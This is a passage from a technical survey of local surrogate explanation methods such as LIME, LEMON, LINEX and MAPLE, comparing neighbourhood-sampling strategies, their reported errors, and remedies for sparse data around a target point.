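All of these methods infer where realistic inputs lie from the same sparse data. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and a method estimates the direction of the curve at the target from a neighbour on one side. The estimate is off by half the angle between the two points, so the error is about 3 degrees for a neighbour 0.1 radians away and about 29 degrees for a neighbour 1 radian away. The number of neighbours also limits how many directions a method can recover. The differences between a target and its five neighbours span at most five directions, so if the manifold has eight dimensions there, at least three are missing.

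EMaP has the same problem because UMAP builds its map from each row's nearest neighbours. The user also has to choose how many dimensions the map has. If the data vary in five directions and the map has two dimensions, EMaP treats the other three directions as off-manifold and adds its noise along them. Vu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs a low-dimensional representation, which can be very hard to compute for complex data.

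A generator trained on few patients like F may change F into a more typical patient. This error would barely affect its average score, because most of the cases in the average are typical. Comparing its output with held-out patients near F would be a better test, but the data contain few such patients. Ademi and colleagues leave targets outside the training distribution to future work. Estimated manifolds are therefore more useful in large data sets with small gaps than for an isolated target.

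### The case for sampling densely around the target

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion and sample close to the target without regard to the data. They blame LIME's errors on the way it draws inputs from the whole range of the data and then gives most of them almost no weight. Suppose there are 5,000 invented inputs with ten independent standardised features, the width is $\sigma = 1$ and the target is at the centre of the data. By the formula for effective neighbours, the weighted inputs are equivalent to about 265 equally weighted ones. With 20 features they are equivalent to about 14, which is fewer than the number of coefficients to estimate.

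A method called LEMON avoids this by drawing every input from a ball around the target. It picks a random direction and then a distance $r$ with probability proportional to $K(r)\,r^{n-1}$, where $K$ is the weight LIME would give that distance and $n$ is the number of features. The factor $r^{n-1}$ accounts for the greater volume of thin shells further from the centre of the ball. All the inputs then get equal weight.

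*Beyond Linear Surrogates* combines this sampling with a surrogate made of splines. It adds up terms such as $\max(0,\, x_j - t)$, which are flat up to a threshold $t$ and rise steadily after it, so the surrogate can bend where the model does. The paper compares the methods on five data sets, three kinds of model and six widths. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the spline method's was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. These are some of the errors for neural networks:

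| Data set | Features | Width $\sigma$ | LIME | LEMON | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9 | 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| Breast cancer | 32 | 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| Breast cancer | 32 | 4.2 (LIME's default) | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

The gains are large, but all these errors were measured on synthetic test points drawn in the same way as LEMON's training points. If the features are standardised, the points for the last row of the table typically lie about 24 from the target ($4.2\sqrt{32}$), while two random patients are about 8 apart, so the errors in that row are mostly for inputs far outside the data. At a width of 0.1, the points are about 0.6 from the target, and the surrogate closely describes how the model responds to small changes in any direction. That is useful to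 someone who wants an explanation true to the model, but it doesn't show how well the surrogate predicts the model's output for the nearest real patient.

*Locally Invariant Explanations*, by Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023), does include a comparison that uses real points. The paper presents LINEX, a method for fitting the surrogate that works with any neighbourhood. LINEX draws two random samples from the neighbourhood and fits a linear model to each in turn, while limiting the size of the coefficients. Under some assumptions, including independent features, a feature whose slopes have opposite signs in the two samples gets a coefficient of zero. If the signs agree, it gets the smaller of the two slopes.

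They combined LINEX with random noise, with MeLIME's generated points and with real rows chosen by MAPLE. The table shows results for the Iris flower measurements and for MEPS, a survey of medical spending. Lower values are better in every column.

| Data set | Fitting method | Neighbourhood | Error at the target | Error on nearby test rows | Difference between neighbours' coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
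| Iris | LIME | Random noise | 0.015 | 0.132 | 0.319 |
| | LINEX | Random noise | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| | MeLIME | Generated | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.219 |
| | MAPLE | Real rows | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.261 |
| | LINEX | Real rows | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| MEPS | LIME | Random noise | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.005 |
| | LINEX | Random noise | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.003 |
| | MAPLE | Real rows | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.007 |
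| | LINEX | Real rows | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.007 |

On Iris, LINEX with random noise nearly matched MeLIME on nearby rows and gave much more consistent coefficients than MeLIME or MAPLE. Dhurandhar and colleagues take this as a sign that realistic neighbours, which can be difficult or even impossible to generate, may be unnecessary. They used no generator on MEPS because generators work poorly on categorical data.

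The two LINEX results for each data set compare the neighbourhoods more fairly because they use the same fitting method. Switching from random noise to real rows cut the error on nearby rows from 0.052 to 0.020 on Iris and from 0.164 to 0.094 on MEPS. When LINEX uses random noise, much of its consistency therefore comes from the fitting method, which shrinks uncertain coefficients. The random-noise results are averages over five noise widths and varied a lot between them, so noise of a well-chosen width may come closer to matching real rows than these averages do.

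### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on what is missing and on whether the user is asking about the model or about realistic cases.

| Situation | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Many records exist without known outcomes | Label them with the black-box model and add them | The model's own training data remain as sparse as before |
| Similar cases exist but are rare | Search for them or collect them | Time, and overall averages need reweighting |
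| Two features move together among the neighbours | Merge them or drop one | No separate effects |
| A feature doesn't vary among the neighbours | Ignore it in the distance but keep it in the surrogate | An average effect, and only if comparable cases exist |
| Neighbours are distant but the model is nearly straight | Widen the neighbourhood and state its range | Local detail |
| A large table has few rows near the decision boundary | Use LUX | Computing time and reliance on SHAP |
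| A large data set has strongly related features, as images do | Generate variations as in POMELO | Training a generator, and credit for features the model may ignore |
| The user wants the model's response to any small change | Sample densely around the target, as LEMON does | Some inputs may be unrealistic |
| The target is isolated and no more data are available | Show the nearest real cases and their distances, without coefficients | No account of what each feature contributed |
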